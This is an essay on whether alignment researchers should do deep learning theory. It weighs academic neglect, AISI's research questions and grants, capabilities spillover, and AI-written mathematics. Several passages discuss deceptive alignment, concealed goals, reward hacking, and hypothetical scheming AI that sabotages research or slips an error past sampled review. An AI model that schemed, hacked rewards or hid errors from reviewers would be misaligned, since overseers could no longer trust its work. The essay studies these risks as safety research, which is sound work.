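Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of the research aims at capabilities and 2 percent at short-term safety, and that both overlaps are 10 percent. Then $r$ is 0.011, and a field of 90,000 academics does as much relevant work as 990 people.

Leech then assumed that this work was worth 80 percent less per unit than work aimed directly at the long-term problem. In the invented example, the 990 academics would count as 198, still more than the 110 researchers in the 2019 review. Leech himself concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the movement's. He meant this as a lower bound because he left out industry and every discipline outside computer science. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers.

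Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put about 30 percent weight on Leech's picture. He thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. Leech had listed nine safety-relevant contributions from two decades of academic work, and two from a single year of the movement's work that seemed more important. Shlegeris guessed that the movement did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. He also doubted that senior academics would be much use as advisers on long-term alignment, which weakens one of the usual arguments for universities.

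The disagreement is mostly about the discount. Another commenter on Leech's post thought that ignorance of the long-term problem might reduce the value of someone's work by only 10 percent, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98 percent. The invented example shows how much depends on this:

| Discount on academic work | 990 academics count as |
|---|---|
| 10% | 891 |
| 80% (Leech) | 198 |
| 95% | 50 |
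| 98% | 20 |

With 110 researchers in the movement, Shlegeris's 70 percent would require a discount of about 95 percent, which nobody has measured. Leech agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting researchers. He later wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

The discount probably also varies by subject. One commenter suggested separating work that improves a whole field from work on a particular problem within it. General work helps with every problem at first, but as the field grows it branches, and progress slows on problems that aren't among its main concerns. Deep learning theory is mostly general work. An academic who explains why networks prefer simple functions helps alignment researchers even without intending to, but is much less likely to discover by accident how to detect a concealed goal.

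Leech expected academic interest in alignment to grow, and there is some evidence that it has. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 call for alignment research proposals drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The applicants included organizations outside academia, and some may have applied mainly for the money, so these figures don't measure the number of academic safety researchers. But the call drew more than four times as many institutions as there were researchers in the 2019 review.

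### Why academics might leave questions out

Academics have to publish, and what gets published isn't always what alignment researchers need. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. They also describe pressure to add an engineering benefit to a scientific paper to make it look relevant. A careful experiment that ruled out a promising sign of deception could be valuable to a safety team, but it might not include a difficult theorem or improve performance.

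A research field can also grow quickly without answering the question that matters. In the discussion of Leech's post, a commenter who was helping to deploy AI in hospital radiology described rapid growth in research on explaining AI decisions, much of it aimed at increasing users' trust. The commenter estimated that more than 90 percent of this research had very little value for understanding how the models worked. Anyone who judged neglectedness by counting explainability papers would have concluded that the problem was being handled well.

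Commercial incentives push researchers toward some alignment problems. Leech quoted Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot trained to minimize dust, which might tear open a couch cushion to get the dust inside. No company could sell such a robot, so someone has to work out how to give it better goals first. This incentive is strong when customers can see the failure, but weaker for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, because the model would still sell in the meantime.

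Access to computing power is a more practical obstacle. UK AISI asks how much the order of the training data affects a model's final behavior. Ten blocks of data can go in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, so researchers would have to train on a random sample of them. Even 30 complete training runs would estimate the variance across orders with a standard error of about 26 percent, if the behavior is normally distributed. A university group can train a small network 30 times but not a frontier model, and the effect of order may change with model size. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers researchers cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

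However much computing power academics had, to study how a particular leading company's model developed they would need the company to save intermediate versions from training and share them. Ji and colleagues could follow a circuit through 154 saved stages of training because they were studying an open model.

A commenter on Leech's post noted that a gap in one area is harmless if research in another can do the same job, but not if safety requires both. Suppose developers needed both a general theory of inductive bias and a way to detect hidden goals. If academics had a 90 percent chance of providing the theory and an independent 10 percent chance of providing the detector, the chance of getting both would be 9 percent, and adding more theorists to work on inductive bias could raise it to at most 10 percent.

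### Two lists of questions

The ten open directions in the paper by Simon and colleagues are a fairly good guide to what academic theorists want to know. Comparing them with AISI's research problems in learning theory shows where the two groups' interests overlap.

| Simon and colleagues' open direction | Closest question from AISI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning | Can models of training predict how the weights respond to the data? | Close |
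| A theory of natural data | Which patterns in the data do networks learn, and in what order? | Close |
| Whether training minimizes some kind of complexity | How does simplicity bias relate to the biases of real networks? | Close |
| A formal definition of features | When in training does a model learn goal-like representations? | Loose |
| Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones | Can a continuous-time model predict where training ends up? | Slight |
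| Understanding and eliminating hyperparameters | Why do some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others? | Close |
| Predicting scaling exponents | Which factors change the exponents? | Close |
| Curvature, features and generalization | Does curvature change sharply when people train a model with AI-assisted oversight? | Partial |
| What makes a good optimizer | Which optimizers favor helpful behavior over deceptive behavior? | Same subject, different aim |
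| Whether different models learn similar representations | Why can the same architecture reach very different solutions? | Opposite emphasis |

Academic machine learning overlaps with the needed work more than one might expect. UK AISI asks about optimizers, learning rates and scaling exponents, which also seem to concern people who want better performance. The overlap may be partly due to how UK AISI chose its research areas. It says it focused on those it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates", and these can still be popular with academics.

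Simplicity is the topic where academic interests best match the needs of alignment. Simon and colleagues ask whether networks minimize some precise kind of complexity and, if so, whether it is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. Hubinger's argument for deceptive alignment and the objections to it depend on the same question, so an academic who answered it would contribute to that dispute even without knowing about it.

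Two groups can study the same subject and still need different answers. Suppose two optimizers reach the same loss, one after 100,000 steps and the other after 70,000. Simon and colleagues want to know why the second is faster. AISI also wants to know whether it is more likely to produce a deceptive model, which researchers can't learn from an experiment that records only the loss. In a case like this, the missing work might take fairly little extra effort, because researchers who have already trained both networks could also test how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

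Of the two lists, Simon and colleagues' focuses on similarities between trained models, while AISI's notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, and asks which training conditions determine the solution a run reaches. Both can be right, because models that share most of their concepts can still have different goals.

Infinite networks come closest to being a purely academic topic. AISI mentions the limit of very small training steps but asks no questions about infinite width or depth. Results about width can still be useful for alignment, for example as rules for comparing small models with large ones.

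### Questions that only the institute asks

None of the ten open directions mentions deception, hidden goals or reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage). AISI has many questions about them. It asks for a "deceptive-goal indicator", a statistic that researchers could measure during reinforcement learning and that would rise when a model was concealing an objective other than the one it was trained on. It also asks at what model size the indicator would jump, and whether a simple scaling law could forecast this.

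To validate the indicator, researchers would need models known to have concealed goals and similar models without them. They could build both, but an indicator that detects deliberately planted goals may miss goals that arise on their own. The forecast would also require a series of models of increasing size. Academics could do much of the early work on open models, but the sizes that matter most are probably too large for them to train.

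AISI also asks how goals form, and whether training passes through distinct phases, some in which a network acquires an internal objective and others in which it has none. It asks whether researchers could reconstruct such an objective afterward from saved versions of the model, the gradients and the training data, and how little a developer would have to record to make this possible. Recording everything is impractical because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it at each of a million steps would take two million terabytes. A theory that identified the few moments or quantities worth saving would be useful to a developer, but none of Simon and colleagues' directions includes developing one.

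Reward hacking offers a more precise example. Training usually increases a proxy, such as the score from a reward model, because nobody can calculate what people really want. AISI asks whether researchers can separate the part of each update that improves the true objective from the part that only raises the proxy. Let $g$ be the gradient of the proxy with respect to the weights and $u$ the gradient of the true objective. A small step $\eta g$ changes them by approximately

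$$\Delta_{\text{proxy}} = \eta\,|g|^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}} = \eta\, g \cdot u.$$

Suppose $g = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$. The proxy rises by $25\eta$, but only the first component of the step, which contributes $9\eta$ of this, also raises the true objective. The other $16\eta$, or 64 percent of the apparent improvement, comes from the second component, which leaves the true objective unchanged. If $g$ were $(-3, 4)$, the proxy would rise by just as much while the true objective fell. AISI wants a bound on how far the two can diverge over a long run, when both gradients keep changing.

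In a real system nobody knows the true objective $u$, but a theorist can invent one for a small simulated task, give the learner an imperfect proxy, and study the gap between the two exactly. This needs no access to a frontier model and could involve the kind of mathematics that conference reviewers like. So limited access explains only some of the difference between the lists. Theorists could work on this question now, and it is probably missing from their list because other questions interest them more.

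The academic agenda does include reinforcement learning. Simon and colleagues ask whether solvable models can be extended to it, as well as to self-supervised learning and image generation. That work could provide tools for studying how goals form, but it would not be enough to determine which goal a model has.

On this evidence, academics will probably develop most of the general theory of inductive bias, data and scaling that alignment researchers could use, though perhaps not for a decade. By default, they are unlikely to do much work on concealed goals or goal formation. One published list can't represent everything done by thousands of academics, some of whom already work on alignment, but it does show where theorists with an explicit interest in safety think the important problems are.

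### Paying academics to take up alignment questions

If academics neglect some questions mainly because nobody rewards them for answering, a funder can change that. The commenter who thought the discount on academic work might be as high as 98 percent concluded that a heavy discount means there is a lot to gain from getting academics to work on the problem deliberately. In the invented example, reducing the discount from 95 to 80 percent would quadruple the value of the same 990 people's work.

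AISI's Alignment Project is a large test of the idea. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, and the total has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received at least 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and in February 2026 announced that it had funded 60, fewer than one in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the full £27 million were divided among the 60 projects. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded may have been weak, but a shortage of willing researchers doesn't seem to have been the main constraint.

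Grants can also attract people who only relabel their existing work. In the discussion of Leech's post, one commenter described a French project that had received AI funding even though the commenter considered it useless for AI. UK AISI tried to guard against this by working with shortlisted applicants on how their projects would help. It also offers each grantee an expert researcher who knows the alignment problem and can discuss ideas throughout the project. This partly addresses Shlegeris's worry about academic advisers, and UK AISI lists Shlegeris among the program's expert advisers.

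Only part of the money goes to learning theory, since the 60 projects also cover fields such as economics and cognitive science. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building an AI designed to be safe from the start. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers received grants for work to make advanced systems more trustworthy and secure.

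The grant closest to the theory of training went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are also both members of the Simons collaboration. They are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an optimizer that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. It is designed to reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, whereas it is hard to predict which solution today's optimizers will reach.

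Such an optimizer could simplify the dispute over deceptive alignment. If its distribution over weights depended only on the loss, and an honest solution and a deceptive one had the same loss, the odds between them would equal the ratio of their volumes in weight space. Ordinary gradient descent follows that ratio less closely. Someone would still have to measure the volumes, and the optimizer would have to work at a realistic scale.

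Silverstein and Ganguli also plan to test whether they can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. An academic physicist might well have developed the optimizer without money from an alignment program. The steering experiment is much less likely to have happened without it, so the grant may have added an alignment question to research that was already under way. Another part of the project examines whether a change to the transformer could speed up training and improve performance, and other funders would also have reason to support that work.

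It is too early to judge the program by its results, since the awards are less than eight months old. In February AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A single grant may be enough for an established professor to add an experiment, but a doctoral student deciding whether to spend five years on goal formation would need more confidence that funding will last that long.

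## Whether alignment researchers should do the work themselves

Academics probably won't do much work on concealed goals unless someone encourages them. Alignment researchers could do it themselves, but this would leave fewer of them for other safety research. The choice depends on how much they would contribute, whether their results would also make AI systems more powerful, and whether the theory could be ready in time to be useful.

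### What a few more researchers would add

In *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* (2023), Spencer Becker-Kahn argues that people worried about the dangers of AI need to build some of this theory themselves. Many of them are counting on interpretability, but making it work quickly and reliably on large models may require mathematics much more general than anyone has now. If so, Becker-Kahn thinks it would be a failure to complain about the gap and do nothing. Industry and academia may not fill it, since many people interested in the science of deep learning don't share the concern about catastrophe that ought to guide the work.

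Becker-Kahn also expects the early work to look unrelated to its purpose, as it did in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The subject begins with details such as how to define the boundary of a triangle. If the corners are A, B and C, the boundary consists of the edges from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. The boundary of an edge is its end minus its start, so the three edges together give

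$$(B - A) + (C - B) + (A - C) = 0.$$

Any closed loop gives zero in this way. A loop that isn't the boundary of a filled-in region surrounds a hole. This lets mathematicians find holes in high-dimensional shapes that nobody can picture. A funder who demanded an obvious link to deception from every early result might stop a useful theory too soon. But people could use the same argument to excuse a theory that never becomes useful.

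Another of Becker-Kahn's examples partly supports leaving the work to academics. Physicists rely on a highly developed theory of Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries such as rotation. A large community of pure mathematicians helped develop it, mostly without any interest in physics. Becker-Kahn considers this fairly unimportant, but the example shows that people who don't care about an application can still build the tools for it. Alignment researchers might then only have to apply what academics produce.

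The commenter who ranked Hobbhahn's proposed field among the least impactful options preferred interpretability, experiments to look for alignment failures in trained agents, and theoretical work aimed directly at alignment. Researchers in several academic fields already want to know why machine learning works, and none of them have settled the question, so the commenter concluded that the problem is neither neglected nor tractable. Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that gradient descent works so well that few people have tried to understand the resulting models, so many easy discoveries remain. The two were talking about partly different things, since the first commenter meant the general question of why training works and the second mostly had interpretability in mind.

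Hobbhahn makes a similar distinction within his own agenda. He thinks the difference between SGD and Adam, a popular adaptive optimizer, is only vaguely related to alignment and already gets enough attention. AISI's question of whether some optimizers favor deceptive behavior gets much less attention, though it concerns the same algorithms. Asking whether a particular question is neglected is therefore more useful than asking whether deep learning theory as a whole is.

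To see how much this can matter, suppose academics spend 50 researcher-years annually on explaining why networks prefer simple functions, and 2 on explaining how a concealed goal forms. Six alignment researchers could join either effort.

| | Preference for simple functions | Formation of concealed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher-years per year | 50 | 2 |
| Total with six more people | 56 (12% more) | 8 (four times as many) |
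| Researcher-years needed for an answer | 500 | 20 |
| Time without the six | 10 years | 10 years |
| Time with the six | 8.9 years | 2.5 years |

The same six people would save about one year on the question about simplicity and seven and a half years on the one about concealed goals. This comparison assumes that the two answers are equally valuable and that doubling the number of people halves the time. The question about concealed goals may have few researchers because nobody knows how to start on it. If it needed 200 researcher-years instead of 20, six more people would reduce the time from 100 years to 25, a much larger saving, but the answer would probably still come too late.

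Becker-Kahn expects the theory to require experienced people who commit to it for many years, and doubts that inexperienced researchers on short-term grants will produce it. When a commenter later asked about progress, Becker-Kahn replied that there hadn't really been any, mainly because too few people were working on the theory, especially people with more experience to learn from. The work is also slow, and it is hard to find a secure job that doesn't demand quick results.

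Many people might work on deep learning theory if they knew that others would too. Suppose ten researchers would each do so only as part of a group of ten. None will start alone, even though all ten would prefer the group to their current jobs. A funder who hired all ten together could solve this problem, whereas ten separate one-year grants might not.

Each researcher also has to consider what they would otherwise do. Suppose a physicist can solve six theory problems a year or design three safety tests, while an engineer can solve two problems or design two tests. The physicist is better at both jobs, but gives up two solutions for each test, while the engineer gives up only one. If the physicist does theory and the engineer designs tests, they produce six solutions and two tests. If they swap jobs, they produce two solutions and three tests. Swapping is worthwhile only if the extra test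 is worth more than the four solutions they lose.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects alignment to come from experiments, as most progress in deep learning has. He thought there were plausibly about 300 alignment researchers in the world, and that very few were trying to solve the central problem of supervising systems more capable than people. On this view, moving even six alignment researchers into theory would be a significant loss to alignment research.

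Aschenbrenner's objection applies more to elaborate proofs than to the wider science of deep learning. He praises research that proposes a way to detect dishonesty without human supervision and then tests it on current models. Hobbhahn's loop of hypotheses and experiments is similar. Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's argument and still study how training produces dishonest models, as long as experiments could soon test their explanation.

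### Whether the results would make AI more powerful

The critic of Hobbhahn's agenda also worried that the research might advance capabilities. For example, if a researcher studying training discovered that only certain parts of a network component matter for performance, developers could remove the rest, make the model larger, and get better results. The critic thought that supporters of such research had to show why it would help alignment more than capabilities, but didn't claim that it was harmful overall.

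The scaling rule μP, which lets developers reuse settings from small models on large ones, is a real example. Suppose a small model takes a hundredth of the computing power of a large one to train, and a developer wants to try 20 learning rates. Trying them all on the large model would take 20 full training runs. Trying them on the small model and then training the large one once would take the computing power of 1.2 full runs. Without μP, few developers would do 20 full runs. They would try fewer settings and probably end up with a worse model. Simon and colleagues list better performance from the same computing power and data among the aims of their theory.

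To estimate the harm from such an improvement, suppose the effective computing power available to developers doubles every six months. A discovery that makes training 10 percent more efficient is then worth

$$6 \times \log_2(1.1) \approx 0.83$$

months of progress, or about 25 days. If academics would have made the same discovery a year later, the developers are 25 days ahead for that year and then no further ahead than they would have been. The harm is therefore smaller when other people are about to do the same work.

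If academics would have published a discovery a year later anyway, alignment researchers also get to use it only a year earlier. A critic who argues that theory isn't neglected should therefore worry less about spillover from it. Spillover is most serious when a discovery is useful to developers and unlikely to come from anyone else soon.

Hobbhahn expects understanding to favor defense because alignment needs it more than capabilities research does. A developer who wants a lower loss can try a change and see whether the loss falls, but a safety team looking for a concealed goal has no such number, so it relies more on understanding the model. This advantage may shrink as training runs become more expensive, because developers can't afford much trial and error on their largest models. μP is valuable to them for that reason.

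The balance also depends on what the theory predicts. Learning mechanics tries to predict averages, and performance is usually an average, so the theory may help capabilities researchers more directly than people who worry about rare or hidden failures. A theory that predicted which of two models with equal loss was honest would have less obvious uses for capabilities, but it would still have some. Customers prefer a coding model whose programs work to one whose programs only look right, so a developer who learned how to train the first kind could sell more and spend the money on larger models.

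Becker-Kahn accepts that the worry is sound. He sees little distinction between alignment and capabilities in technical work on how networks function. He also thinks theorists have to follow their instincts to find the right questions, so they can't be sure of avoiding the dangerous ones. But he adds that the work is so slow and academic that capabilities researchers neglect it too.

One precaution is to keep some results private or share them only with a small trusted group, as Hobbhahn suggests. But this could make it harder to collaborate with academics, who need publications, and Hobbhahn counts the chance to work with them among the attractions of his agenda. Fewer people would also be able to find mistakes. The researchers would have to recognize a dangerous result before they published it, which may be difficult if they can't foresee how others will use it. And if another group soon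 finds the same thing, secrecy only delays the spillover.

If engineers can't use academic theory, as Chan reports, it can't do much to speed up capabilities, but there is also less reason to expect safety teams to use it. A critic who calls theory both useless for safety and dangerous for capabilities has to explain why it would help one and not the other. The best explanation is probably that theory's main successes so far have made training cheaper or better. Supporters, in turn, can't cite μP as proof that theory is practical and then treat spillover into capabilities as negligible.

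### Whether a theory could be ready in time

Simon and colleagues point out that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, and they expect their own list of open questions to take about a decade. Becker-Kahn calls the strategy "a long timelines game", meaning it has a real chance only if the most dangerous AI systems are still a long way off. Aschenbrenner wanted research with a plan that could solve the problem in less than five years.

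Someone can still reasonably work on a theory that will probably come too late. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous systems are more than ten years away, and theory will help only in that case. Better safety tests would help either way. The theory then has to be at least five times as valuable as the tests when it arrives in time. That is possible if tests can't detect a deceptive model and a theory could. But the required ratio rises quickly as the chance of a long wait falls, reaching 20 when the chance is 5 percent.

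These figures are based on the assumption that a theory has no value until it is complete, but Simon and colleagues point out that parts such as μP are already useful. Narrow questions also take less time than general ones. In the example with six researchers, the work on concealed goals would finish in 2.5 years. Lack of time is therefore a stronger objection to a general theory of deep learning than to a theory of one kind of failure.

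Proofs take so long that developers may have moved on to different methods before a theorist has finished, and Becker-Kahn thinks this makes it difficult to choose the right level of generality. A result about one optimizer may become irrelevant, while a result about all possible learners may be too weak to use. Still, *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* describes a decision to work where interpretability and deep learning theory meet, despite doubts that current algorithms will scale up to human-level AI. That decision is easier to defend if the methods of study are likely to carry over to new algorithms, even when particular results don't.

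AI systems might also shorten the wait. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work at the present rate. If people work at that rate for two years and AI then makes the research four times as fast, the remaining eight years of work will take two, and the theory will be ready in four years. This improves the prospects for theory but weakens the case for working now on results that AI could soon prove quickly. In this example, only a fifth of the work happens before the acceleration, and doing that part early saves little time.

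Simon and colleagues consider the more extreme possibility that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists who use AI or work with it. Evidence from mathematics since they wrote this in April 2026 has made their prediction less certain.

### What AI systems have achieved in mathematics

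In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems in a challenge called First Proof. They posed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, so no model could have learned the answers in training. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers tried models such as Gemini 3.0 Deepthink and GPT-5.2 Pro, which gave a confident answer to every problem. Experts accepted only two of the proofs. OpenAI also used unreleased models and believed at least six of their proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians identified possible gaps in at least one.

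Eight months later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published about nine groups of results for every hundred problems. This isn't quite a success rate, because the company chose which results were significant enough to publish. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

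Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, as saying that one of the proofs would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honors in mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already said that AI systems had gone this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a leading researcher.

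The release also contained mistakes. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI removed three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, but the share with errors could be much higher because experts have checked only some of the proofs. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the results but hasn't endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The unconfirmed claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

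If many of these results survive checking, rigorous mathematics may no longer be as slow as Becker-Kahn assumed. The release is also evidence against the expectation that people will remain closely involved, at least after someone has stated the problem precisely. But OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

Theorists of deep learning have few problems as well defined as those. They could ask a model to prove a tighter bound on the volume of weights that fit some data, but not yet that training avoids concealed goals, because there is no accepted mathematical definition of a concealed goal. Someone has to decide which definition captures the danger and which assumptions are realistic. As AI gets better at proofs, making those choices is likely to become a larger part of a human theorist's job.

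### Automating alignment research

In a 2025 essay about using AI to do alignment research, Carlsmith worries most that AI will greatly accelerate the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human experts. People would then probably run out of time. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is very important to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

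The main difficulty may be telling whether the research is good. Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them. The easiest to evaluate is research where people try to improve a clear metric, which is common in capabilities work. Ordinary science is harder, but scientists can test a hypothesis with experiments and mathematicians can check a proof. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it.

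Most of deep learning theory is ordinary science in this sense, since it consists largely of proofs and of predictions that researchers can test by training networks. It should therefore be among the easier parts of alignment research to automate, which weakens the case for training many more people to do it. Deciding what would count as a concealed goal, or whether a toy model resembles the real danger, is closer to conceptual research. People are less likely to be able to trust AI with this part soon.

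Researchers can also prepare for the automation of alignment research. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research and few experts to give feedback, and that both may be crucial for training AI to do this research. A theorist who writes out a clear problem, a correct solution and the reasons other attempts failed provides both examples and feedback. The same person may later be one of the few who can judge an AI's solution.

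The prospects also depend on whether the AI systems are scheming. A schemer might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Even if the systems aren't scheming, developers might not devote enough time, staff or computing power to automated safety work. Carlsmith considers all these failures plausible, but thinks there is a real chance of success and that people should try very hard.

### Whether people can check theory written by AI

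A computer can check part of the work. About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection have versions in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. Verification catches errors such as a wrong sign, but it doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important, or whether its definitions match what a safety team needs.

Suppose an AI system tries to prove that training makes deception rare, and its formal definition counts an answer as deceptive only if the supervisor marks it false. If training brings the share of marked answers below 1 percent, Lean will accept a proof that less than 1 percent of answers are deceptive under this definition. The proof is correct, but the definition leaves out every lie the supervisor missed.

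The assumptions need checking too. If a theorem applies only when each layer has at least as many units as the square of the number of training examples, a million examples would require layers of a trillion units. If the theorem's statement is short and clear, a person can notice either problem without following the whole proof. Formal proofs can therefore save people much of the work, but someone still has to understand what the theorem is about.

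Some of the new manuscripts are hard even for experts to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favorite problems in the collection and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that mathematicians have also questioned whether AI-written proofs are clear enough for others to build on.

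The amount of material is also a problem. An expert who needed two weeks to check each of the 372 groups of results would take more than 14 years to check them all. The model took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro to produce them, if each group counts as one result. Many experts can share the work, and most of these results don't matter for safety. But an AI system that produced alignment theory at this rate could easily overwhelm the few people able to judge it.

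Reviewers could check a random sample. If they examined 20 proofs and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of all the proofs were wrong, since

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

Checking a random sample of 20 of the 372 results might be enough to survey a model's mathematical ability, but not if safety depends on one particular theorem. If a scheming model placed a single error among the results, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of missing it.

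Deep learning theorists have an advantage over pure mathematicians because they can test a theory by experiment. If an AI system claimed that a certain order of training data made small models dishonest, researchers could test the claim by training small models on the data in different orders, without having to trust the AI's reasoning. But such experiments are most convincing for behavior that people can recognize in models they can afford to train, and can't directly confirm that a much larger model isn't hiding something.

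For work that people can't check directly, Carlsmith suggests studying the AI system that produced it. Researchers could see how the system behaves on tasks with known answers and infer how it will behave on tasks people can't check. Carlsmith thinks this can be very powerful if researchers can rule out scheming. However, the inference depends on how the system generalizes from the first kind of task to the second, which is the same problem as with the coding model and its supervisor. People would need some understanding of generalization before they could fully trust an AI's theory of it, and that understanding would have to come from experiments or from theory they could check themselves.

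Simon and colleagues make a related argument that people should keep developing theory they can read. People who want AI to be safe will need to oversee it unless they trust AI systems to police themselves, and a readable theory gives them somewhere to start. This seems their strongest reply to the claim that AI will do the work first, and it applies even if AI is much better at theory than people are. But it supports learning and testing theory more than proving every result by hand. A safety team could get a readable theory by asking AI for simpler proofs and explanations, then checking whether these led to correct predictions.

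Mediafax reports that the mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement calling for science centered on human understanding and asking researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Many mathematicians value understanding for its own sake. In alignment it also has a practical purpose, because people may have to rely on a theory written by one AI system when deciding whether to release a similar one.

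### When to do theory, collaborate or work on something else

Doing theory makes the most sense for an alignment researcher who is unusually good at it and has a question that academics are unlikely to answer. The question should be narrow enough that work on it could produce something useful within a few years, such as a measurement that distinguishes two kinds of solution with the same loss. The researcher also needs experienced colleagues and several years of funding. Someone who expects AI to write most proofs soon could still do theory, but should spend more time on definitions, experiments and checking than on long proofs.

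A safety organization may also want a few theorists on staff even if they publish little. If it plans to rely on AI-written theory, it needs people who can spot a bad definition or an unrealistic assumption. Hiring them only after the theory arrives would be risky, because that skill takes years to acquire.

Collaboration is better when academics have already done most of the work. Hobbhahn suggests that alignment researchers could take full-time jobs following academic research and explaining what it means for safety. He thinks they would often only have to add "the last 10%". For example, if a university group has spent 50 weeks comparing two optimizers and an alignment researcher can test the same networks for dishonesty in five more, the safety result takes about a tenth of the effort of starting from scratch.

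Working with academics could also bring more of them into alignment research. Hobbhahn expects research on the science of deep learning to be easier to publish than much other safety work, and thinks academics often respond better to technical questions than to abstract arguments about catastrophe. He regards these as secondary benefits that can't justify a project with little direct value. Collaboration is less suitable if the results may be too dangerous to publish, or if the question can be answered only inside a company with access to its largest models.

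Other safety work is the better choice for people who expect dangerous systems within a few years and see no part of theory that could help by then. They could design tests, improve supervision, or study failures in current models. Such work is also better for a good engineer who would be only an average theorist, and for anyone who believes that the core of alignment has little to do with how neural networks learn. A researcher who thinks theory is valuable, but whose only available position is on a question that 50 people already work on, would probably do more good elsewhere.
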